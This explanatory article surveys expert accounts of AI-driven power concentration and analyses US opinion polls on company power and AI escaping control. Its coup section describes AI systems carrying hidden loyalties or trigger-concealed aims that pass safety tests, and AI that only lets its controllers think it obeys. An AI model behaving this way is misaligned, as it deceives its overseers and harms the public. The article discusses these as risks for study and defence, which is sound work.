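# How the public sees the risk that a few people will control powerful AI

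## What experts fear when a few people control AI, and how surveys can ask about it

Researchers associate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with several dangers, including concentration of power. The term means that a small group of people or organisations gains lasting, disproportionate control over others because it owns or commands the most capable AI systems. The group might be a company's owners, a government's leaders, or both acting together. People who write about the danger are mostly concerned with AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials, engineers and office staff, and that its owners could run in very large numbers.

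Pollsters have asked the public about AI for more than a decade, but most of the evidence on who people think will control it comes from the United States in 2025 and 2026. That evidence is harder to interpret than it looks, partly because experts distinguish several similar-sounding dangers that most people have had no reason to separate. A poll of the same hundred people can also produce a figure of 70 per cent or 3 per cent, depending on what the pollster asks.

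### Who ends up in control

The AI Risk Repository, a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 kinds, one of which is "power centralization". MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines this as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", especially those that own or have access to powerful AI. According to the entry, the result is an unfair distribution of benefits and a more unequal society.

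This wording combines two outcomes that can occur separately. A head of state with an obedient AI police force could dominate a country without getting any richer. Incomes could also become more unequal, because AI helps some trades and ruins others, without any group gaining power over the rest. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, uses the same catalogue but shortens the entry to the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI. The shorter version is closer to what most writers on the subject fear.

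*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an essay that adapts sociologist Max Weber's formula, defines power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". The part about resistance matters most, because it separates power from influence. A company whose AI assistant a billion people use gladly has influence, but it has power in this stronger sense when those who object, including legislatures, can no longer do anything about it.

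The neighbouring dangers are easiest to tell apart by asking who is in control once the damage is done.

| Danger | Who is in control at the end | Closest entries in the MIT catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | A small group of people, through AI that they own or command | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits |
| Loss of control | AI systems that act against human wishes and that people cannot correct or stop | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
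| Misuse | Often the same people as before; the culprit does harm but need not rule anyone | Disinformation and surveillance; fraud; cyberattacks and weapons |
| Economic inequality | Possibly nobody new; some people have far more money and better work than others | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality |

Misuse causes the most confusion in practice because it refers to what someone does with AI, while concentration of power refers to who holds power as a result, and one can lead to the other. A scammer who uses AI to imitate a grandchild's voice misuses it but gains only money. A government that uses AI to watch its opponents and spread propaganda across the country also misuses it, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists both cases under malicious actors. But if the government's surveillance works and lasts, it also concentrates power.

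Experts also mean something more extreme than today's inequalities of power. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* starts with the present, in which more than 800 million people live on under $3 a day, the world's three richest men together own more than $1 trillion, and nearly six billion people live without free and fair elections. She calls this a problem in its own right, but notes that much power is still spread out and that global income inequality is falling. She worries that AI could concentrate that remaining power too. Someone who tells a pollster that technology companies have too much power may be thinking of present concerns such as prices, privacy or lobbying, or of the future Hadshar describes, in which complaining would make no difference. A percentage alone doesn't show which of these respondents had in mind.

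### Seizing power without followers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, describes how a small group could use AI to seize state power. In such a coup, AI replaces the soldiers, officials and workers the group would otherwise need.

The argument starts from the fact that no ruler so far has been able to rule alone. Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, stall, leak or leave. The plotters who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but their attempt collapsed within days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building. Even a secure dictator has to keep enough generals, police officers and tax officials on his side. This dependence has meant that a usurper must persuade, pay or frighten some minimum number of people,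 though it has never guaranteed anyone's freedom.

Advanced AI could let a leader seize power with almost no one's cooperation. If an army replaces soldiers with autonomous weapons to keep up with its rivals, somebody has to decide whose orders the weapons follow. A head of state could press for his own commands to come first, whatever the constitution requires, and the soldiers who might have refused to fire would be gone. AI could also replace the civil servants who now slow down unlawful instructions or tell a newspaper about them. Strikes would lose force too, since a new regime could use AI to keep power stations and ports running. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this danger as an AI workforce with a singular loyalty to the institution's leader.

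In that case the loyalty is at least visible to anyone who reads the system's instructions. A developer could also build in a hidden loyalty. The AI would pass its safety tests, appear to respect the law, and serve one person's interests when an opportunity came. Because developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next ones, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached systems inside the armed forces. Few people would need to know about it. Davidson and his colleagues cite laboratory demonstrations in which a model conceals a trained-in aim until a trigger appears. The basic technique therefore exists, though these demonstrations are far from showing that it would work across an army's systems.

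The remaining route is exclusive access to advanced AI, which doesn't require the AI to be disloyal. If a handful of executives or officials had AI that was far better than any human expert at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, while everyone else had something weaker, they could increase their power step by step until they were able to seize control.

One objection to these fears is that courts, opposition parties, newspapers, rival companies and other branches of the armed forces will also have AI, which they could use to resist a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that once AI does AI research better than people do, the leading project may improve much faster than its rivals, and a modest lead could become a very large one. A coup also doesn't need to overpower everybody. Past coups have succeeded with a small part of the armed forces, as long as the rest stayed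 out of it.

How good the reply is depends on how far ahead the leader will be, which nobody can yet observe. The objection seems strong if several developers stay close together, but it loses most of its force if one of them pulls away. Many of the safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore aim to keep the gap small or expose hidden loyalties. They include several independent suppliers for critical government systems, wider sharing of the strongest capabilities, and loyalty audits.

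The people best placed to stage a coup are also well placed to remove such safeguards. *Extreme power concentration*, the version of Hadshar's essay on the site of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, concedes that power-seekers in authority might do so. The organisation ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but does not claim to know how solvable it is. For now it advises most readers to bear the risk in mind and leave direct work on it to people well placed to do it, since badly executed plans could backfire.

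### Losing power with nobody seizing it

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outcome comparable to that of a coup could come about without anyone setting out to seize power. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human work on which those institutions depend. Much like the coup argument, the paper starts from the premise that institutions treat people tolerably well largely because they need them.

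In the economy, a firm may replace some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow or lose business. Managers then hand over decisions too, because the software makes them faster and, by the usual measures, better. Most of these steps look like good management, and none is sinister. But workers whose labour nobody needs have little to bargain with, and as their incomes shrink, firms have less reason to make what those workers want.

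Governments face a similar pressure. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and usually to give them a say. A state that could draw its revenue from AI companies, and staff its offices and police with AI, would have much less reason to do so. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises Kulveit and colleagues as arguing that this leads to a techno-bureaucratic state that works effectively but has lost the mechanisms of democratic participation. Culture would change at the same time, as AI produced more of what people read, watch and believe, and people would find it harder to organise against these changes.

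The argument depends on these changes happening together. Ordinarily, people can use one kind of influence to make up for losing another. Workers who lose out in the market can vote for a party that taxes the winners, and voters whom the government ignores can strike or start a newspaper. If people's economic, political and cultural influence all weaken at once, they may not have enough of any one kind to restore the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this loss of influence could become permanent, and that solving alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system do what its designers intend, would not be enough to prevent it. Even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, people in general could still lose control of the outcome.

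It is less clear who is in control in this scenario than in a coup. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts the scenario under "gradual loss of control" and classes it as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. Its flowchart runs from capable AI to widespread use, then to people losing paid work, and finally to their being unable to afford what they need to survive. One could equally describe the late stages as concentration of power if a few owners still direct the companies and ministries that no longer need anyone else. The classification matters for reading opinion surveys because someone who fears for her job is worried about an early step in this chain, but it would be a stretch to count her as fearing the end of it.

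The most common doubt about gradual disempowerment is that people would notice and do something. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, develops this objection in detail. He finds that such scenarios treat technology as the cause of change and society as merely its object, with each harm making the next one worse. Conflict and organised resistance hardly appear, though history has plenty of both. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people must still decide to walk through it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response published online, also asks why people could not respond to these problems as they emerge. It guesses that they are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also disputes the premise that handing decisions to AI is bad, arguing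 that humans are often selfish and incompetent and that an AI that really served them might do better.

Defenders of the argument question who would respond, and with what means. They argue that companies and state bodies will deploy most AI systems, and that these institutions serve the public less faithfully than they appear to. For example, a citizen might ask an AI adviser how to stop her own disempowerment. The adviser might tell her that the government needs radical reform but give her no practical help in achieving it, because that same government oversees the adviser.

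Jedlička's history shows that a smooth slide is far from inevitable, and the flat path in the scenarios looks too tidy. But most of the resistance in that history came from people whose labour somebody needed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. In that case, people who object while they still have bargaining power would be in a much better position than those who object later. Jedlička argues that a society's response to AI depends on what its members believe about it as well as on what AI objectively does. He compares this to a run on a bank, where a belief that the bank will fail can make it fail. On that view, public opinion about AI is one of the causes of the outcome.

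### A group that only believes it is in command

The plotters' AI might not obey them, though the coup argument has so far assumed it would. To seize a state with AI, a group has to give AI systems force and considerable discretion. It also has to remove the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, but those people could also have noticed the systems misbehaving. Guarding against disloyal people could therefore easily lead the group to lose control to the AI. Just after the coup, citizens could not tell whether the AI was serving the junta or only letting the junta think so.

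Concentration of power and loss of control share some causes and some remedies. An auditor looking for a loyalty that an executive planted in an AI system faces nearly the same technical problem as one looking for an aim that arose by accident in training. In both cases, the system behaves well in tests while concealing the loyalty or aim. Keeping humans in military chains of command also helps with both risks, because a person who can refuse an unlawful order can also report a malfunction.

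Other remedies conflict with each other, most obviously over the number of developers. If only two or three organisations build the most capable systems, inspectors can watch them closely, and the developers feel less pressure to cut corners to beat a rival. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists that pressure as a separate risk, under "competitive dynamics". But two or three organisations that nobody else can match are what people worried about concentrated power most want to avoid. Moving the work into a single government project makes this problem worse, because it puts the strongest AI and the state's monopoly of force under the same leadership.

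*Distribution*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, argues that giving more people access to advanced AI makes it more likely that one of them will use it to do harm, while tight control leaves it with a small group. Compromises are possible, such as having a small number of developers answer to several independent overseers, though this relies on the overseers staying independent.

Because of this conflict, poll readers can infer little about which danger people have in mind when they say they want "more control of AI." Someone afraid of runaway AI might want the government to take charge of it, while someone just as afraid of the government might want to prevent that.

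### What a survey figure counts

Pollsters who want to measure fear of concentrated power first face a wording problem, because everyday English blurs the distinctions in the table above. "Losing control of AI" can mean losing it to the machine or to the machine's owners. "AI in the wrong hands" can refer to a terrorist, a swindler or a president. A question that used the full MIT definition would mention both concentrated power and inequality, so pollsters couldn't tell which one worried the people who answered yes. A clearer question would specify whether the controller is a few companies, the government or the AI itself. Even then, the wording may carry a frame, which is an account of who causes the problem, who is harmed and what should be done. "Billionaires will use AI to rule over ordinary people" and "AI may increase the influence of large firms" describe overlapping possibilities,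 but pollsters have no reason to expect the same answers to both.

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research mainly from North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how researchers frame their questions, whom they sample and when they ask. They also distinguish what people think about something from how they feel about it and what they do. They draw on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and the vast majority of the questions concern what people think. A respondent can sincerely judge a danger to be serious yet feel little about it and never change a vote over it.

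This is one reason to distinguish concern from salience. Concern is how worried someone says they are when a survey names a risk. Salience is how readily a risk comes to mind and how much weight it gets relative to other risks or issues. Pollsters mostly measure concern with a prompted question, which names the risk or offers a list to choose from. They need an open question, which people answer in their own words, to find out what comes to mind.

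In an invented example, a pollster interviews 100 people about AI. She begins with an open question, "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", and 3 people mention that a few people might use it to control everyone else. She then shows a list of risks and asks for the three most important, and 20 people include this one. Finally she asks directly, "How concerned are you that a small group could gain too much power through AI?", and 70 say they are concerned.

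All three figures can be true at once, without anyone having lied or changed their mind. Most of the 70 recognise the risk as bad when asked about it but would not have mentioned it themselves. A campaigner could honestly report that seven in ten people are worried, and a sceptic that 97 in 100 did not think of the risk, but either would mislead an audience that took the figure for the whole of public opinion. The order of the questions also matters. If the pollster had asked the direct question first, more than 3 people would probably have "raised" the risk in response to the open one, because she had just told them about it.

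The middle figure is easy to misread because it depends on which risks are listed and how they are divided. When everyone picks exactly three risks, the shares add up to 300 per cent. The average share is therefore 30 per cent on a list of ten risks and 15 per cent on a list of twenty, so a risk picked by 20 per cent of people is below average on the first list and above average on the second. Splitting a risk into separate items can also lower its ranking. If the list offers "companies gain too much power" and "governments gain too much power" separately, people who fear concentrated power in general may divide between them, and both items then rank lower even though people are just as worried.

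Open questions avoid the list, but someone has to judge how to sort the answers. "The rich will own everything" might go under inequality or under concentration of power. "It'll take over" sounds like loss of control, but the speaker may have had a company in mind. With only 3 mentions in 100, two or three such decisions could double the figure or reduce it to zero. It is also unclear why people leave a risk out. It may not trouble them, another worry may have come to mind first, or they may never have heard the idea put in a way they could repeat.

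Experts may rate a risk as severe when a survey names it, even if large companies do not raise it in their own publications. In an expert survey that Saeri and colleagues use for comparison, 272 specialists who rated all 24 risks in the MIT catalogue placed power centralization among the five most severe. The researchers also searched the public documents of the 100 largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the same risks, in any wording. They found that 41 per cent of the companies acknowledged discrimination by AI systems and none acknowledged power centralization. Companies have obvious motives to stay silent on this subject, and the sample excludes several leading AI developers that are unlisted, so the comparison is weak evidence of how readily the risk comes to mind. It does suggest that ordinary people are unlikely to pick up the idea from what big companies publish.

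Survey results also depend on who answers. In a random sample, researchers draw people by chance from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a register of postal addresses. They can then calculate how far chance is likely to move the result from the truth. With n respondents and a true share p, about 95 per cent of samples fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the true share. For 1,000 people and a share of 70 per cent, that is just under 3 percentage points either way. For a share of 3 per cent, it is about 1 point, or a third of the share itself, so a rise from 3 to 4 per cent between two such surveys could easily be luck. The formula covers only chance error, not errors caused by bad wording or by people declining to take part.

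Many surveys instead use an opt-in sample, made up of people who volunteered for a panel or a study, often online and for a small payment. Pollsters then weight the answers so that traits such as age, sex and education match the national population. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, and some of those could matter a good deal on this topic. For example, people who fill in online questionnaires may be more comfortable with technology than other people. The direction of the error is hard to guess, since Dreksler and colleagues find that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can also be more worried about particular risks.

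Opt-in surveys can still show how wording affects answers. If researchers randomly assign two wordings within one panel and the answers differ, the wording is the likely cause, whoever the volunteers were. These surveys give weaker support for treating the 70 per cent figure as the share of a whole country.

Comparing survey results over time is also hard because people's idea of AI keeps changing. A respondent in 2026 pictures a different AI than she did in 2019. Answers may also reflect a passing mood if the survey runs in the week of a widely reported accident. In early 2025, Dreksler and colleagues found a lack of high-quality tracking studies, which put the same question to comparable samples year after year. Two polls by different firms are a poor substitute for such a study because their wording and panels differ.

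## Polls that ask directly about company power and about AI escaping control

In May 2026 the online polling firm YouGov asked Americans for CBS News (2026) whether AI companies and developers "are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" Respondents answered yes or no to each of four possible aims. Seventy-eight per cent said yes to "Give themselves more power", the same share as said yes to replacing human workers. Democrats were the most likely to say yes on power, at 83 per cent, but 75 per cent of Republicans did too.

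Respondents also credited the companies with better motives. In the poll, 71 per cent said the companies wanted scientific and medical advances, and 68 per cent said the companies wanted to make tasks easier for people. Since 78 per cent said the companies wanted power, the overlap with the 71 per cent must be at least 49 per cent of respondents, so at least about half of American adults think the companies want both power and scientific and medical advances.

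The wording doesn't specify what sort of power the companies want, or over whom. Someone who thinks OpenAI wants to outsell Google can answer yes, and so can someone who thinks its owners want to rule the country. The question is also about what companies are trying to do, so a respondent could answer yes but not worry because they expect the companies to fail.

### Whether the companies have too much power

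Napolitan News Service's *Strong Majority Says AI Gives More Power To Tech Companies Than Users* (2025) reports a smaller majority for a milder statement. In July 2025, 59 per cent of registered voters said that AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it. A voter could agree with this without being alarmed, just as she might agree that a bank has more power than its customers. In the same survey, 36 per cent were unsure whether AI threatens national security, which suggests that many voters had not yet formed a view on the larger questions about AI.

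Campaigning organisations paid for the polls that ask whether the companies have too much power. One is the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the largest technology companies, which hired the polling firm Morning Consult in December 2025. According to Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties*, 61 per cent of registered voters said Big Tech has too much influence over policy in Washington. Forty-nine per cent thought President Trump was carrying out a pro-Big Tech agenda when he made AI policy, and only 13 per cent thought families or workers benefited most. These questions come closer than the others to a fear that experts take seriously, of a company and a government acting together. The group's own release, Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026), slightly overstates the result, because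 the poll covered only registered voters and just under half of them saw a pro-Big Tech agenda.

The other sponsor, the Little Tech Association, represents about 200 smaller technology companies. Its founding members and largest funders are the start-up investor Y Combinator, the encrypted-email provider Proton, the coding service Replit and the review site Yelp. Such firms have a commercial interest in limits on their giant rivals. The association commissioned a YouGov survey in July 2026. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports the results but paraphrases the questions. In the survey, 71 per cent said large technology companies have too much power, and 2 per cent said they have too little. State and federal agencies using existing antitrust (anti-monopoly) laws against technology companies had the support of 68 per cent, and 3 per cent were opposed. Bipartisan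 efforts to strengthen those laws had the support of 67 per cent, and 4 per cent were opposed.

In those last figures, nearly three in ten people took neither side. Opposition of 3 or 4 per cent is unusually low for a question of economic policy, and a pollster who gave respondents a reason to object would probably have found more.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include several of the largest technology companies, hired the firm Echelon Insights in April 2026 to ask voters about antitrust in the context of the race against China. According to NetChoice's *72% of Americans Want Regulators to Focus on Lowering Prices* (2026), more voters think that breaking up technology companies would hurt the United States in that race than think it would help. NetChoice also reports support for the "consumer welfare standard", under which regulators judge a company mainly by whether it harms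 consumers, for instance through higher prices, and do not treat its power as an offence in itself.

Both polls may well be accurate. A voter can think that the companies are too powerful, want lower prices, and doubt that a break-up would help against China. Each sponsor asked about the views that suited its case. The Little Tech figure of 71 per cent is more credible than its sponsorship alone would suggest, because CBS News, which has no stake in antitrust law, found that a similar share thought AI companies were seeking power. The finding that almost no one opposed antitrust action has no such independent support.

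### Who gains from AI

Pollsters have also asked a related question about who will profit from AI. In a May 2026 poll for *The Economist*, YouGov found that 64 per cent of Americans think it slightly or very unlikely that AI will create economic gains that benefit everyone. Only 8 per cent thought it very likely. Because the question asks about everyone, someone who expects AI to enrich nine people in ten should still answer that this is unlikely. The question also doesn't specify who would gain, so a respondent may picture a few billionaires with all the money, or office workers doing well while lorry drivers lose their jobs.

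The advocacy group TechEquity surveyed Californians in 2025 and found that 59 per cent believed AI will "most likely benefit the wealthiest households and corporations," according to Futurism. This is closer to concentration of power because it specifies who gains, but it is still about money. It also groups households with corporations, so respondents could not choose only one of them.

A comparison across polls suggests that Americans treat economic inequality and company power as separate matters. In October 2026 the polling firm Ipsos asked about several risks of AI for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 54 per cent saw a high risk of greater economic inequality, including 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans. The gap between the parties was 30 points, compared with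 8 points in the CBS News poll on whether AI companies want more power. Some of the difference may come from the format, since one question asks about the size of a risk and the other about a motive. Still, many Republicans who see no high risk of inequality seem willing to believe that the companies want more power, and a pollster who used inequality as a stand-in for concentrated power would miss them.

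| Poll | Who commissioned it | Dates | Respondents | Answer reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | News organisation | 13–15 May 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 78% say AI companies encourage its use to give themselves more power |
| Napolitan News Service | News and polling service | 23–24 July 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | 59% say AI gives its makers more power than its users |
| Morning Consult, in Axios | Tech Oversight Project, a critic of Big Tech | 17–19 December 2025 | 1,800 registered voters | 61% say Big Tech has too much policy influence |
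| YouGov, in Axios | Little Tech Association, rivals of Big Tech | 6–13 July 2026 | 1,275 US adults | 71% say large tech companies have too much power |
| YouGov | *The Economist* | 9–11 May 2026 | US adults | 64% think gains for everyone unlikely |
| TechEquity, in Futurism | TechEquity, an advocacy group | 2025 | Over 1,400 Californians | 59% say the wealthiest households and corporations will most likely benefit |

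### Big Tech or Big Government

Each of these polls was taken only once, so they cannot show whether the worry is growing. Fox News has asked twice whether Big Tech or big government is the greater threat to the country's future. In June 2026, 52 per cent of registered voters chose Big Tech and 47 per cent chose big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, the figures were 35 and 58 per cent.

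Fox correctly calls this a 28-point reversal, since big government led by 23 points in 2019 and Big Tech led by 5 in 2026. Big Tech's share rose by 17 points, of which 11 match the fall in big government's share and 6 match the fall in the share of people who chose neither, from 7 per cent to 1. The net shift from big government to Big Tech was therefore 11 points, which is a large change in opinion but much smaller than readers might assume from the 28-point figure.

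The 5-point lead may be an accident of sampling. Fox interviewed 1,002 voters drawn at random from a national voter file, and its stated margin of error of 3 points applies to each share separately. The margin on a lead is wider, because each respondent who switches from one answer to the other lowers one share and raises the other. With shares p₁ and p₂ and n respondents, the margin on the lead is 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n). For 52 and 47 per cent of 1,002 people, this is about 6 points. The result is therefore consistent with anything from an 11-point lead for Big Tech to a 1-point lead for big government, and weighting the sample probably widens the range somewhat.

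The evidence for the swing is much stronger. The lead moved by 28 points between the two surveys, and if the 2019 poll was of similar size, chance alone would rarely move it by more than 8 or 9. A change of president also seems unlikely to explain the swing, since Donald Trump was in office both times.

It is harder to tell whether AI explains the change. Chris Anderson, a Democratic pollster who runs the survey with a Republican colleague, says that voters are asking whether rapid growth has "concentrated too much power in institutions largely outside of public accountability." That is close to the experts' worry, but it is Anderson's interpretation, and the choice that Fox reports does not mention AI. Americans have also had other reasons to think less of technology companies over those seven years. In the Little Tech survey, 90 per cent were concerned about how large corporations collect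 and use their personal data.

Some of those reasons involve AI but have little to do with who rules. In the same Fox poll, 67 per cent of voters opposed data centres, the large computing sites that AI runs on, in their own area. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll that gave opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons. Of these opponents, 72 per cent picked electricity costs and 64 per cent picked water use. A voter angry about her electricity bill could reasonably name Big Tech as the greater threat. Anderson may still be right, and a pollster could test this by mentioning AI to a random half of respondents and seeing whether that half chose Big Tech more often.

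The forced choice also doesn't show how many people fear both government and companies. A respondent who expected a head of state to stage an AI-enabled coup with a company's help would have had to pick one. Republicans and independents split about evenly, while very conservative voters chose government by 11 points. Some of those voters may fear AI in the government's hands, and the Fox figures put them on the opposite side from people who fear AI in a company's hands.

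### Whether AI could escape control

Polls find similarly large majorities when they ask about AI itself. In October 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked how important various AI goals are for the US government to pursue. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

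A month earlier, on 13–15 September, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news organisation Politico. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63 per cent say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That figure combines the 17 per cent who thought AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and the 26 per cent who saw a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). A further 15 per cent saw a very small risk and 7 per cent none, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish report on the poll. The remaining 15 per cent presumably gave no opinion.

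Without the "moderate" answers, the total falls to 37 per cent, close to what other pollsters have found with stricter wording. In the October ABC News and *Washington Post* poll, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of the 3,008 registered voters surveyed for the magazine *The Argument* thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. So roughly a third of Americans see human extinction through AI as a serious prospect, and a further quarter see some real chance of it.

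The fear was already common before the news that preceded the Politico poll. *The Argument* found its 27 per cent between 29 May and 3 June, months earlier. Politico's interviews began in September, the day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, published a call to slow development, and shortly after a researcher left his company with a warning about human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll later that month, 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news about calls for a slowdown. The September news may have raised the numbers, but the change of wording makes it impossible to tell by how much.

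That Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults also included a question about AI companies that did not raise the matter of their power. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 per cent worried that the companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. This question is about carelessness, whereas the CBS News question about motives is about ambition. Safety rules are the remedy for a careless company, but an ambitious one could follow them all and still end up with more power than anyone should have.

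A September 2026 survey by CBS News and YouGov came closer to separating fear of what people will do with AI from fear of what AI will do on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people will use the models to do harm. But the people they have in mind may be foreign. In *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms*, CBS News' director of surveys, Anthony Salvanto, reports that many Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm people. This fear of foreign misuse may even lead someone to want a stronger American developer working closely with the American state.

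Voters also seem to worry less about AI escaping human control than about economic disruption. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, reports that voters leaned towards the economy when the foundation's pollster asked which of the two worried them more.

### Whose control counts as human control

The AP-NORC question is about "human control" but doesn't specify which humans. In a year of news about AI systems breaking out of tests, respondents would naturally take it to mean that people should be able to stop or correct an AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the poll, brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". An AI that obeyed every order from an executive or a coup leader would still be under human control in this sense. The 8 in 10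 who want human control have therefore expressed no view about concentration of power, and some might be content with an outcome that others would dread.

Some respondents surely mean control by people like themselves. In the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll that Futurism describes, 67 per cent thought AI will have consequences beyond "our control", and "our" can mean humanity's, the country's, or that of ordinary people as opposed to the industry. A respondent who takes it to mean ordinary people has a worry close to the fear of concentrated power, but she gives the same answer as someone who is thinking of robots.

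People often want human supervision when asked about specific uses of AI. The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by Rutgers University, asked about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision in these areas without human supervision, and that between 45 and 54 per cent would keep AI out of these decisions altogether. The human supervisor here is an employer, a lender or a parole board, so supervision guards against a machine's mistakes but does not limit the institution's power.

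People agree less when pollsters name who would control AI, and many trust none of the options. In December 2025 Fox News found voters divided over whether Congress or the technology industry should steer AI. Men and voters aged 65 and over preferred Congress, while women and younger voters preferred that the industry monitor its own creations. In the Little Tech survey, fewer than one in five people trusted Big Tech to manage AI development, and nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, including small businesses, state and local officials, Congress and the Trump administration. The AP-NORC poll found that about 4 in 10 people trusted neither the Democratic nor the Republican Party on AI.

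Answers about which level of government should regulate AI also depend on the question. Voters polled by Morning Consult favoured letting states make their own AI rules over prohibiting them from doing so, by 57 to 24 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 52 per cent of adults wanted the federal government to lead on regulation and 15 per cent wanted the states to, with a third unsure. The two results are compatible, since someone can want Washington to lead and also object to a ban on state laws, but either result alone could mislead.

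Most poll questions about power name companies, although in the experts' coup scenarios a government is at least as likely to be the controller. Quinnipiac's March 2026 telephone survey of 1,397 randomly selected adults included two questions related to government power, both about the military's use of AI. Americans opposed, by 51 to 36 per cent, letting the military use AI to select targets. They were evenly split on military use of AI in surveillance "for security purposes", with 45 per cent in favour and 44 per cent against. The youngest adults, born from 1997 on, opposed it by 58 to 36 per cent. The phrase about security gives respondents a reason to approve, and a question about watching the government's critics would surely get less support.

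The June 2026 Fox poll also found that 79 per cent of voters felt that they control technology and 20 per cent that technology controls them, the same as nearly 30 years ago. Respondents were probably thinking of their own phones and computers. A person can feel in control of those and still believe that a few companies have too much say over the country. So concern about Big Tech grew without a matching rise in the feeling that technology controls people's own lives.

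### What agreement with one statement is worth

People tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts to them, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. In the CBS News poll, at least 68 per cent of respondents agreed with each of the four motives, including the flattering ones. Some of the 78 per cent who said yes to power might have said yes to most things about AI companies. Acquiescence is unlikely to explain the whole majority, since power drew 10 points more than making tasks easier.

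Part of the agreement may also reflect a general feeling about power. In YouGov's *Power of Groups* (2026), a survey of 2,170 adult citizens also from May, only 32 per cent thought that people like them have a lot of power or some power in the United States, and 41 per cent said "not much". People who feel they have little power will probably agree that technology companies have too much, and might say the same of banks, lobbyists or the courts. Without a comparison with such groups, the 71 per cent in the Little Tech survey does not show that people are uneasy about AI, or even technology, in particular.

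Individuals' answers about AI also change considerably over time. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, first in February or March 2026 and then in June or July. They calculated the correlation between the first and second answers, where 1 means a perfect match in people's relative positions and 0 means no connection. It was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centres in the respondent's area. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months. People have probably thought more about local data centres than about who will control advanced AI, so their answers on company power may well be less stable than these.

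Annenberg could not check that, because its survey covered AI's effect on 13 areas of life, from jobs and privacy to children's safety and the creative arts, but not the power of companies or of government. General surveys of AI often omit this subject, so most of the polling on it comes from one-off questions and from sponsors with a cause. All of the polls here cover the United States, where the largest AI companies are domestic. In a country that buys its AI from American or Chinese firms, a question about company power would partly be a question about foreign power, so the American percentages are a poor guide to how people there would answer.

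*The Argument*'s survey shows most clearly that people can agree with a warning about AI without giving it much importance. It found that 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as an important issue. That leaves only about 2 per cent who both thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues. They make up roughly 7 per cent of the voters who thought extinction likely, close to the 6 per cent of all voters who put AI in their top two. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but voters who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than voters in general to treat it as a leading issue.

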